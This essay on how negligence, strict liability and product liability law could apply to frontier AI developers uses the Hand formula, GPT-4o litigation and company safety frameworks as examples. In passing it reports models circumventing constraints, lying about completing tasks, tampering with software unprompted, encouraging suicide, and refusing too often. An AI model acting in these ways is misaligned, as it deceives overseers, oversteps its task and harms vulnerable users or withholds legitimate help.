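Two years after the barge case, in *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), Hand conceded that statistics on the probability of an accident are hardly ever available. Such statistics are even scarcer for AI, because no developer has yet caused a $50 billion accident that could be used to estimate the odds.

Suppose two honest experts disagree about the first example. One thinks the tests would cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which makes them worth $5 million. The other thinks they would cut it by 0.5 points, which makes them worth $250 million. The delay would cost $20 million, so the verdict depends on which expert the jury believes.

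The jury can start with the break-even point. Spending $20 million to avoid a $50 billion loss makes sense if it lowers the probability of that loss by more than 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500. Jurors then only have to decide whether the true reduction was larger than that. The experts' disagreement is also a reason to run the tests, since testing is how the company would find out which of them was right.

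A very large L creates the opposite danger. With a potential loss of $50 billion, a claimant could justify almost any precaution by asserting a small probability of harm that nobody can disprove. A judge should therefore require evidence that the risk was real, such as the company's own test results or accidents with similar models, before multiplying the probability by the loss.

The burden of a precaution includes the benefits that other people lose because of it. Suppose the model in the first example helps doctors diagnose rare diseases, and patients would lose $40 million in benefits during the delay. The total burden rises to $60 million, which is more than the $50 million of expected harm, so releasing the model without the extra tests would be reasonable. But suppose the company could give the model to hospitals immediately and make everyone else wait, reducing the patients' loss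 to $5 million. The burden would then fall to $25 million, and releasing the model to everyone immediately would again be careless.

Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a model that answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Like FIRE, he expects broad liability to make such a model refuse too often. Under negligence, the company pays only when giving the information was unjustified. He admits that jury mistakes and expensive trials could make companies too cautious even under this rule, and he thinks judges may need to dismiss many such claims early. That would be hard for judges who have seen only one side's evidence. A company can easily document its benefits from revenue and user numbers, but the harm that better precautions would have prevented is always an estimate.

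### The precautions a court would examine

In *Negligence & AI* (2026), Elizabeth Och, a litigator at the law firm Hogan Lovells, writes that lawsuits over AI are really about human judgement, including how people designed, monitored and limited a system. She adds that courts often decide cases years after the events, when the technology has changed, and must work out what was reasonable at the time.

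**Testing.** Capability tests show what a model can do, such as whether it can help a novice make a pathogen. Behaviour tests show what it tends to do when nobody asks for anything harmful. The Raines' complaint over GPT-4o, as Ramakrishnan summarises it, alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google release by one day. It also alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for its effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed.

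If the Raines prove their account, the burden of longer testing was little more than launching a few weeks behind a competitor, which few jurors would find heavy. The Raines would still have to show that longer testing would have revealed the tendency that harmed their son, and that OpenAI would then have fixed it.

Companies also know what to look for. In a METR report from May 2026, developers acknowledged seeing models circumvent constraints and lie to users about completing tasks. A developer that did not test an agent for such behaviour would find it hard to claim surprise. Choosing training tasks carefully is another precaution. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was not using very long or real-world tasks that might plausibly teach a model to seek power.

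**Safeguards** include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block them. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics, including parts of cybersecurity. A precaution like this has a low burden because the user still gets an answer, so a company would have trouble explaining why it didn't take one.

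According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model tampered with software that outside targets relied on, although nobody had asked it to. A jury couldn't infer from the simulation how often this would happen in the real world, but the result would make it very hard to defend running the model without those classifiers.

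A company can stage access to a model by releasing it to trusted users before everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a hacking-capable model from the public but gave it to organisations that look after critical infrastructure, so that they could fix their weaknesses before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, lets users verify their identity to do high-risk security work. Staged access preserves much of a model's benefit while reducing the danger, so a company that released a comparable model to everyone on the first day would find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

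**Monitoring.** Ramakrishnan imagines a user who dies by suicide after a model gives him information that helps him do it. The developer had not installed readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of his distress. Ramakrishnan thinks courts might set a high bar for such claims but should not rule them out, and he notes that several developers now monitor for signs of distress. Monitoring also takes away some of users' privacy, and a jury should count that loss as part of the burden even though it does not appear in the company's accounts.

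An employee, a criminal gang or a hostile state could steal a model's weights, and even a careful company may be unable to stop a determined intelligence agency. A claimant would need to show that reasonable security would have stopped the particular thief. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if they fail to secure their plants, and they would hold AI companies responsible in a similar way. The comparison supports a duty, but it is less useful for deciding whether a company has breached it, because nuclear operators work under detailed federal security rules and an American jury has no equivalent for model weights.

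A company cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so it has to take reasonable care beforehand, which should include testing what the model does with its safeguards removed. Open release also has benefits. It lets outside researchers study the model, lets defenders use it, and reduces the control a few large companies have over the technology.

Ramakrishnan thinks publishing even a model with strong hacking abilities may often become desirable once equally capable models are common, because criminals would gain little from one more. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted in April 2026 that open Chinese models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models within a year and a half. That forecast would not excuse a company for publishing such a model immediately, because defenders could repair a great deal of software before open models caught up.

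### Can releasing the model be the careless act?

Sometimes no test or safeguard would have made a model safe enough. Gabriel Weil believes negligence law cannot address these cases because it covers the precautions a company takes during an activity, not the decision to engage in it. If nobody knows how to predict or prevent a model's behaviour, he argues, a court cannot identify a precaution the company failed to take.

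Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman struck by a cricket ball outside the ground. Lord Reid wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk, but the club won because the risk had been small.

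Courts do leave some choices unquestioned. A lorry driver who takes a longer, prettier route exposes more pedestrians to danger, but few judges would let a jury find him careless for that alone. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms, under which ordinary driving is acceptable but releasing a system that carries a significant risk of unpredictable harm is not. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent, and the developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

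His argument is strongest for a model that is too dangerous to release in any form. Weil's doubt has more force for a useful model with a moderate remaining risk. The Restatement's commentary suggests that judges may adopt a no-duty rule when a claimant says that merely making a product is negligent. A company might therefore keep a case from a jury by persuading the judge that the claimant objects to the product as a whole.

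### What the rest of the industry does

The classic authority on industry custom is Learned Hand's opinion for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio broadcasts had forecast the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver. The tugs' owners could point out that only one towing line supplied radios, but Hand held them liable because a reliable set was cheap and gave the barges a great deal of protection. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade may lag behind, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

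Following industry custom is still evidence in a defendant's favor, and a company that omitted a precaution all its competitors took would be in serious trouble. According to Choi, the law would expect a reasonable AI developer to know the commonly used techniques, but not to adopt recent research before it is well established in practice.

With only a handful of frontier companies, "custom" may mean the choices of three or four firms. One cautious company can then show that a precaution is practicable, as the towing line with radios did. Hand treated that line's radios only as evidence, and still asked whether they were worth having. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further, imposing extra penalties on a developer and personal liability on its directors if it carelessly caused a catastrophe that a comparable developer's precaution would plausibly have prevented.

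Written standards may help establish what is customary. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards such as the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, can already carry legal weight through negligence law. Choi is less hopeful about that framework. It lists broad values such as safety, resilience and fairness, leaves the thresholds to human judgement and states that experts disagree on how to measure those values. A juror could not learn from it whether a week of testing was enough. Codes of practice written under a statute can be more specific.

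### Companies' own frameworks and promises

Most frontier AI companies publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous abilities they test for and which safeguards they will adopt if they find them. Och expects claimants to quote these frameworks as evidence of what reasonable care required, so a document meant to advertise good practice could be used to show that the company fell short. American courts usually let juries consider a company's internal rules without treating every violation as careless. The company can reply that it set itself a higher standard than the law requires. Och advises companies to keep having policies but to write ones they can follow.

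A claimant might cite a change Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

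Removing the promise does not lower the legal standard, and a claimant could still cite the old version to show that Anthropic once thought a pause was practicable. Anthropic's best answer is that a unilateral pause would prevent little harm if a competitor soon released something just as dangerous. The Hand formula gives that argument some weight, since it measures a precaution's benefit by the harm it would prevent. The argument is much weaker if Anthropic's own model injured the claimant before any competitor had a comparable one. It also resembles the tug owners' excuse that nobody else was taking the precaution.

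Both sides can cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra. Critical is the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework, which ranks dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Two days later it began offering a restricted version to selected customers.

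If somebody later used Astra in an attack, OpenAI could say that it had recognised a danger, slowed down and restricted access. The victim could point out that OpenAI had given the model its highest danger rating and started selling it the same week. Whether the release was careless would depend on how well the restrictions worked, which the rating alone cannot show.

American rules of evidence generally stop claimants from using the precautions a company adds after an accident to prove that it was careless before, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make improvements. Hugging Face therefore could not use the controls OpenAI tightened after the break-in to prove that OpenAI's July testing was careless. But if OpenAI claimed that better controls had been impossible in July, Hugging Face could use the later controls to show that they were feasible.

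On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can sue to enforce it, but a negligence claimant could still cite it as evidence that six large companies considered outside audits practicable. If a company signed and then skipped the audit, it would struggle to argue that an audit was too burdensome. A company that did everything in the accord would have some evidence of care but could still lose, because the terms are too general to settle how much testing a particular model needed.

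### Should developers have a professional standard?

The law judges doctors and lawyers differently from tug owners. A doctor is careless if she departs from her profession's established practice, but where there are several schools of thought, she may follow one that most doctors reject. Choi considers this customary-care standard arguably better suited to AI than ordinary reasonable care. Ramakrishnan reports that Chinmayi Sharma's *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) also proposes a professional standard modelled on medicine.

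Choi's main reason is that software engineers have argued for decades about the right way to write software, with little evidence that one approach is clearly safer than another. The ordinary standard works well when a community broadly agrees on what is sensible, as it does about speeding. If AI developers disagree as software engineers do, a jury would have to choose between rival approaches it cannot assess, and could penalize a developer for using a sound one.

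He denies that the professional standard would amount to self-regulation. Experts would have to testify under oath about the industry's practice, and a company could still be liable for conduct that is plainly unacceptable by any school's standards. He suggests compiling lists of the worst AI practices, as the Federal Trade Commission has begun to do for cybersecurity.

The tug case shows the risk of the change. If tug owners had counted as professionals, the court would have compared them with other tug owners, and they would probably have won. Medical customs are also easier to trust than those of frontier AI development, because doctors need licences, owe their first loyalty to patients and follow practices that people outside their employer have tested. In frontier AI, a few competing companies set the customs, often in secret, and the people most at risk may never have chosen to deal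 with the companies. The decision to shorten a test may also come from an executive rather than the engineer whose profession would supply the standard.

Choi himself suggests that AI developers may agree on good practice more than software engineers have, because the most capable models use similar methods and the community that builds them is small. If they do agree, the ordinary standard of care will work and the case for a special one will weaken.

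Choi also considers stricter alternatives, such as the "utmost care" that innkeepers owe their guests. He doubts that anyone could say what such a standard would add in practice if nobody can yet define reasonable care, and he fears that it could in effect become strict liability.

### Proving carelessness inside an opaque model

Anyone can see that a trench has no lamp, but a claimant harmed by a chatbot has to find out what happened inside the company, because even the model's makers cannot read it like a set of instructions. She must obtain internal records and hire experts to explain them. Och adds that the company may have updated the model since the injury, so it can be hard even to establish which version caused the injury.

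Suitable experts are scarce. Ramakrishnan notes that many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares. Independent testing groups depend on the same companies for access to models, and academics have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry. A claimant with a strong case might settle for little, or never sue, because proving carelessness would cost too much.

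Negligence law has long had a partial remedy for claimants who cannot identify the careless act, called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone inside had done wrong, but the court allowed him to win because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. One version of the rule requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the harm. That fits AI badly, because users and other businesses also influence what a model does. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, a claimant can instead show that this kind of accident ordinarily happens because people in the defendant's position are careless.

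Ramakrishnan builds on that version. He would let a claimant's case reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness if she shows that a model clearly malfunctioned. His examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. The claimant would still have to prove duty, causation and damage, and the company could still present evidence of its care. In a stronger version, the jury would have to find for the claimant unless the company proved it had been careful.

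He suggests that a court could define a malfunction by reusing his two tests for widening the duty, one based on human wrongs and the other on clear safety expectations, or by asking whether the model acted against its developer's specific intentions. Product liability already has a similar rule for clear malfunctions. He could not simply copy the rules on manufacturing defects, because those usually concern one badly made item, whereas a model's flaw is present in every copy.

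A general worry about easier proof is that claimants would stop investigating companies. Lawsuits over other products have exposed dangerous conduct inside companies, but a claimant who can win with a chat log has less reason to search for internal memos. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. He also expects claimants to keep looking, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can bring punitive damages, extra damages meant to punish. The Raines' allegations about the shortened testing support this prediction.

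The definition is a harder problem. "Encouraging suicide" is easy to identify when a chatbot does it explicitly, but a model that responds sympathetically to a frightened user may later appear to have confirmed a delusion. If companies cannot tell which responses are acceptable, they may make chatbots end such conversations abruptly, which could leave a distressed person worse off.

A widely used model may fail somebody even if its failure rate is tiny. This also weakens Ramakrishnan's argument that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either missed a highly significant risk or knew of it and released the model anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two chatbots each have 50 million conversations with vulnerable people. The careful company's chatbot encourages self-harm once in 10 million of them, and the careless company's once in 100,000. The careful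 company should expect about five terrible cases and the careless one about 500. Each will almost certainly face at least one lawsuit, and the chat logs in the two lawsuits could look identical.

The rate distinguishes the companies, and only they are likely to know it. This supports the stronger version of the proposal. A company with five cases could defend itself by producing its records, while one with 500 would have to explain them or lose.

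## Should the company pay even when it was careful?

Under ordinary negligence law, a developer that took reasonable care does not have to pay when its model hurts someone, so the injured person bears the loss. American law has two kinds of liability that can make even a careful company pay, one for abnormally dangerous activities and one for defective products. No appeal court appears to have applied either to a frontier AI model.

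### From a flooded mine to section 20

In 1860 a Lancashire mill owner, John Rylands, hired an engineer and contractors to build a reservoir on his land. They found old mine shafts beneath the site but did not seal them properly. When Rylands filled the reservoir, water burst through the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher worked nearby. Rylands himself had not been careless, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held that he had to pay. In the lower court, Mr Justice Blackburn had reasoned that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in or answer for the damage. In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

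The American doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities developed from that decision (Henson 2024, *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*). Under Section 20 of the Third Restatement, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting is the standard example. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, adds the example of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development in much the same way.

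Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity covers only the kinds of harm that make it abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954), vibrations from blasting frightened mother mink on a distant farm into killing their young. Washington's supreme court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of that kind of harm is not what makes blasting abnormally dangerous. By the same reasoning, if a court thought a model abnormally dangerous because it could design pathogens, the developer would not be strictly liable for a poisoning caused by the model misidentifying a mushroom.

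### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

A claimant would first have to identify an abnormally dangerous activity. Releasing a model is a weak candidate, because courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. Ramakrishnan quotes the Restatement's comment that the danger of guns lies in their improper use, not their sale. A developer that publishes a model's weights can compare itself to a gun seller, but one that runs a hacking agent on its own computers looks more like a company that blasts with explosives.

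Section 20 also requires that the risk remain even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Criminals do not take reasonable care, so the section is a weak basis for claims over terrorism or cybercrime, even though developers' published warnings are often about those dangers. It is better suited to claims over harm that a model causes on its own initiative.

Even then, the claimant may have trouble relying on section 20. California alleges that OpenAI tested its hacking agents in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a better sandbox would have contained them, reasonable care would have removed the danger and section 20 would not apply. The more carelessness a claimant proves, the weaker her argument for strict liability becomes, though she then has a good negligence claim. Her section 20 argument would be stronger if nobody yet knew how to contain such agents. OpenAI's reply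 to California, that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, is close to evidence of this.

Henson thinks AI suits strict liability because its makers do not fully understand what it can do. But that argument makes it harder for claimants to show the foreseeable risk that section 20 requires. The best answer is Abungu's argument about negligence, that a company can foresee a general kind of harm without being able to predict the particular accident.

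The doctrine also covers only physical harm. It would not help the customer whom a sales agent defrauded, and it might not help Hugging Face either.

Whether frontier AI is in common usage depends on how a court describes it. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes enormous computing resources. But the Restatement's commentary treats electricity wires and gas mains as common, even where one company runs them all, because they reach most buildings in a community. A court could treat a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users the same way. It would be harder to call training a model that can attack a power grid common, at least for now. Ramakrishnan expects more developers, including some outside the United States, to build models with highly dangerous abilities, which will weaken the argument that they are uncommon and could cause claimants to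 lose.

Judges would have some freedom to decide whether strict liability applies. According to *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, once the doctrine becomes a policy tool, nothing stops judges from classing an undertaking they favour as ordinarily dangerous. The more lenient negligence rule then works as an economic subsidy. A judge who wanted American AI companies to stay ahead of foreign ones could class their work as ordinarily dangerous for that reason.

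Some courts still use an older test from the Second Restatement, published in 1977. Judges weigh six factors: the degree of risk, the size of the likely harm, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Under the last factor, an AI company could argue that its model's benefits outweigh its dangers. The location factor matters little for software that people can use from anywhere.

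Henson applies the six factors to a tool that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care and that favoured white patients over Black patients, and concludes that it arguably meets the test for strict liability. The example is awkward because if a developer could have removed the preference by choosing better data, reasonable care would have eliminated the risk. She also proposes dropping the factors on common usage and location for AI, which suggests that the existing test does not fit AI well. She does not want strict liability for every injury involving AI.

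### The argument for making careful companies pay

Weil's main argument concerns incentives. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) gave tort law a subsidiary role in governing frontier AI, mostly filling gaps until regulation was in place. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people.

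Suppose a developer has taken every precaution a court could reasonably demand, and its model still causes an expected $20 million of harm a year. Under negligence the developer owes nothing, so liability gives it no incentive to invent a better precaution. Under strict liability it would owe the $20 million, so it would have reason to spend up to that much a year on research that eliminated the harm. This argument for strict liability is strong in the case of AI, because reliable ways of controlling models may not exist yet, and developers are best placed to find them.

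Strict liability would also reduce what claimants have to prove. In a negligence case, a claimant who blames skipped tests must also prove, as the Raines would have to, that the tests would have prevented the injury. Weil argues that this will be difficult because AI models are so opaque.

Ramakrishnan replies that American courts already relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and that type of accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. In a 1962 case, a captain decided not to search for a sailor who had probably been in the sea for hours. The court awarded full damages, although nobody could show that a search would have saved him. Under strict liability, judges would have no finding of carelessness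 to justify relaxing the requirement. Ramakrishnan speculates that they might then dismiss more cases in which it is unclear whether the model contributed to the injury.

Henson would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each American nuclear operator to insure against accidents. If the damage exceeds the cover, every licensed operator must contribute a share, up to a limit. If regulators class the accident as extraordinary, operators give up their usual defences, so victims need to prove only causation and damage.

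The shared layer would give frontier companies a financial reason to monitor one another's safety. But Price-Anderson caps the industry's total liability, so victims or taxpayers bear any loss above the cap. Henson defends limited liability as a way to encourage a useful industry. Weil worries more that companies will ignore the largest losses.

### Punitive damages for a disaster that has not happened

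In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could compensate the victims. Nobody could sue after human extinction, and a much smaller disaster could bankrupt the company responsible. He therefore wants courts to make companies pay for those risks before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller accidents that reveal them. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes such accidents as "nearly catastrophic".

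Suppose a flaw in a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a loss of $1,000 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion. The same flaw also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller accident, with $100 million of damage that the company can pay for. To make the company face the whole $1 billion, a court would have to award $100 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, because there is only a 1% chance that the company will have to pay.

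In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil explains that under his formula, a measure that reduced the catastrophic risk would reduce the punitive damages a company should expect, while one that made only the smaller accidents rarer would just reduce the compensation it pays. The table applies this to the example.

| What the company does | Chance of the smaller accident | Expected catastrophic loss | Punitive award if the accident happens | Punitive damages the company should expect |
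|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves the chance of the smaller accident | 0.5% | $1 billion | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Halves the chance of catastrophe | 1% | $500 million | $50 billion | $500 million |

The scheme fails if the company eliminates smaller accidents, because courts would then have no case in which to make the award. Weil accepts that companies might suppress the warning signs without reducing the underlying danger. To reduce this temptation, he would make the award depend heavily on how closely the accident is connected to the catastrophic risk.

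American law does not allow such awards now. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change.

Legislation might not be enough, because the US Constitution also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be lawful. The award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), in which the Court upheld a $10 million award on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But TXO had acted in bad faith, and Weil's proposal would also apply to companies that were careful.

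The award is hard to calculate because it depends on the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred. Weil points out that juries routinely estimate compensation, and he expects the total compensable harm from a model to be fairly easy to estimate too. The chance of catastrophe is much harder to estimate. If one expert puts it at one in a million and another at one in ten million, the award is $100 billion by the first estimate and $10 billion by the second, and there are no past accidents to show who is right.

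The company might also be unable to pay. If it had $5 billion in assets, a 1% chance of a $100 billion award would give it an expected loss of only $50 million, far below the $1 billion that Weil wants it to consider. If the smaller accident were 50% likely, the award would fall to $2 billion, which the company could pay. The idea therefore works best when a dangerous model is likely to cause a modest accident before a catastrophic one. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability deals poorly with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to cause a smaller accident first. He also thinks it would not make sense to hold the first company to reach a new capability liable for harm done by rivals who rush to catch up.

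His remaining tool is compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, which Harvard College (2026) listed in its notice of a talk he was due to give in February. A developer could not train or release a model that no insurer would cover. This would bring in an outsider with money at stake before anything goes wrong, but the insurer would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as the jury.

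### Benefits, misuse and bankruptcy

Ramakrishnan objects that a developer under strict liability pays for all the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic chatbot saves 1,000 lives a year and contributes to ten deaths through plausible mistakes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. If the developer earns $20 million a year from the chatbot and pays $5 million for each death, it loses $30 million and will probably withdraw the chatbot. Under a negligence rule, it would pay nothing for those deaths and the chatbot would stay available.

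Weil replies that governments should subsidise useful kinds of AI with grants, tax credits or prizes. That would work if the subsidy were precise enough, but Ramakrishnan points out that a developer could collect a general subsidy and still switch off the diagnostic feature. Officials would have to pay more than $30 million a year to keep that feature running, and do the same for every other ability worth preserving. He doubts that a legislature would create such a scheme or that officials could run it.

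The objection is much stronger against strict liability for everything a model does than against Weil's use of section 20, because frontier models aren't abnormally dangerous on account of mistaken diagnoses. But a narrower rule needs a boundary. Ramakrishnan asks how a court should classify a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to separate them is to weigh the harm each is likely to do against the reasons for releasing it, which courts already do in negligence cases. Legislatures do draw such lines, though, and an imperfect one might still work for the most extreme abilities.

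Strict liability is also harder to justify when other people misuse a model. A university might, for example, carelessly adapt a copy of a model to diagnose rare diseases and misdiagnose a patient. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable if it had no reason to distrust the university. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer could not foresee them all or easily insure against them. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), California's supreme court gave a similar reason for not holding companies that make sound parts liable for other firms' dangerous products.

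Strict liability can also give a company that might go bankrupt worse incentives than negligence does. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets and two ways of releasing a model. Each carries a 1% chance of disaster, but the safer release would do $1 trillion of damage and the more profitable one $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful and so wasn't liable.

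Negligence has an advantage here, but it may be small. If the developer has $5 billion and a 50% chance of persuading the jury, the safer release cuts its expected loss from $50 million to $25 million. It also spares everyone else $40 billion in expected damage. A company that could earn an extra $100 million from the riskier release would choose it under either rule. The example supports Weil's case for insurance and early punitive damages as much as Ramakrishnan's case for negligence.

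Strict liability could also reward companies for releasing models in ways that make harm hard to trace. If a developer runs a model on its own servers, its logs may show that a hacker used it. If the developer publishes the weights, victims may never learn which model the hacker used. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence offers some protection, because choosing the riskier release without a good reason can itself be careless. Strict liability has no similar rule to offset the advantage of being hard to trace.

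### When the model is a defective product

American product liability also began as a way to help claimants who could not find out what had gone wrong. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and the majority of California's supreme court ruled for her on the ground of negligence. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but would have held the bottler liable without proof of carelessness, because an injured customer can hardly know how a factory works. The court adopted strict product liability in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home power tool.

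Courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a weak bottle in a batch of sound ones, and the maker is liable for it even if the maker was careful. Chatbots rarely have such defects, because their flaws are usually present in every copy. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable warnings or instructions about a foreseeable danger. A developer could warn users that its chatbot sometimes encourages delusions, but the warning would do little for a user already convinced that his mother was plotting against him, and it would not protect her.

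Most AI cases would therefore be about design. Under the risk-utility test, a jury weighs the likelihood and severity of the harm against the cost and disadvantages of a safer design. The Hand formula uses almost the same quantities, so design claims resemble negligence claims. In *Lambert v. General Motors* (1998), a California appeal court ruled that a jury could not find both that a vehicle's design was sound and that the company had designed it carelessly.

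California's version still helps claimants, because once a claimant shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That would be valuable against an AI developer, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence about how often its model fails.

California also uses the consumer-expectations test, which comes closer to true strict liability because no one has to identify a better design. A chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself would plainly fail the test. Ramakrishnan, who usually defends negligence, is open to strict product liability for malfunctions this clear, but he would rather handle them through negligence, using his rule that a clear malfunction lets the case reach a jury.

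He worries most that product liability directs jurors to the finished product and away from the company's conduct. If a company instructs its model to please users above all, that instruction is arguably a design choice. But developers do not choose a model's weights individually; training produces them, sometimes along with tendencies nobody wanted. Asking for a safer design in such a case is an indirect way of asking how well the company tested the model. And if an employee ignored an alert about a dangerous user, the model's design may have been sound.

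Sharkey, who favours product liability for AI, argues that developers' choices about training data and testing can support a design-defect claim. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks jurors may give those choices the wrong weight. That risk would matter less if claimants always brought a negligence claim as well, though he fears that confusion over design could affect that claim too.

Consumer expectations can also conflict with the safety of strangers. A developer could train an open-weight model to resist requests that might help someone start a pandemic, but this would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists. A jury applying a test built around consumers might give too much weight to the biologists. European product law avoids some of this problem because its standard is the safety that people are entitled to expect.

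### Where nobody sold anything

Even if every court agreed with Judge Conway that a chatbot can be a product, product liability claimants would still need to show a sale or some other commercial distribution, and ordinary internal use involves neither. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that doesn't release a model but uses it on public message boards to persuade people to buy the company's other chatbots. If the model convinces a psychotic man that his brother is an enemy and he attacks the brother, the developer is not liable to the brother under product liability law, though it could still be liable in negligence.

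If thieves steal a model, or an enemy intercepts it on its way to a government laboratory, the developer has not distributed it. For theft, Ramakrishnan cites a useful negligence precedent, *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which followed the death of a Florida man in the 2001 anthrax attacks. Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal misuse. Model weights are easier to copy than anthrax and do no harm until someone runs them, but the comparison would be natural for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon.

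Free releases are harder to classify. A company that gives away a product to promote another part of its business can count as a commercial distributor, so a firm that publishes a model's weights to attract customers to its paid services might be liable. A research group that publishes similar weights with no commercial motive almost certainly would not be, even if the victim's injury were identical.

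Courts could close the gap by treating every release as a distribution, but product liability usually covers everyone in the chain of supply. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a hobbyist who downloads a free model and builds it into an application that anyone can use. If the model gives a suicidal user dangerous information, the hobbyist could be strictly liable along with the developer. A court could exempt the hobbyist, but each exception would make the law harder to predict.

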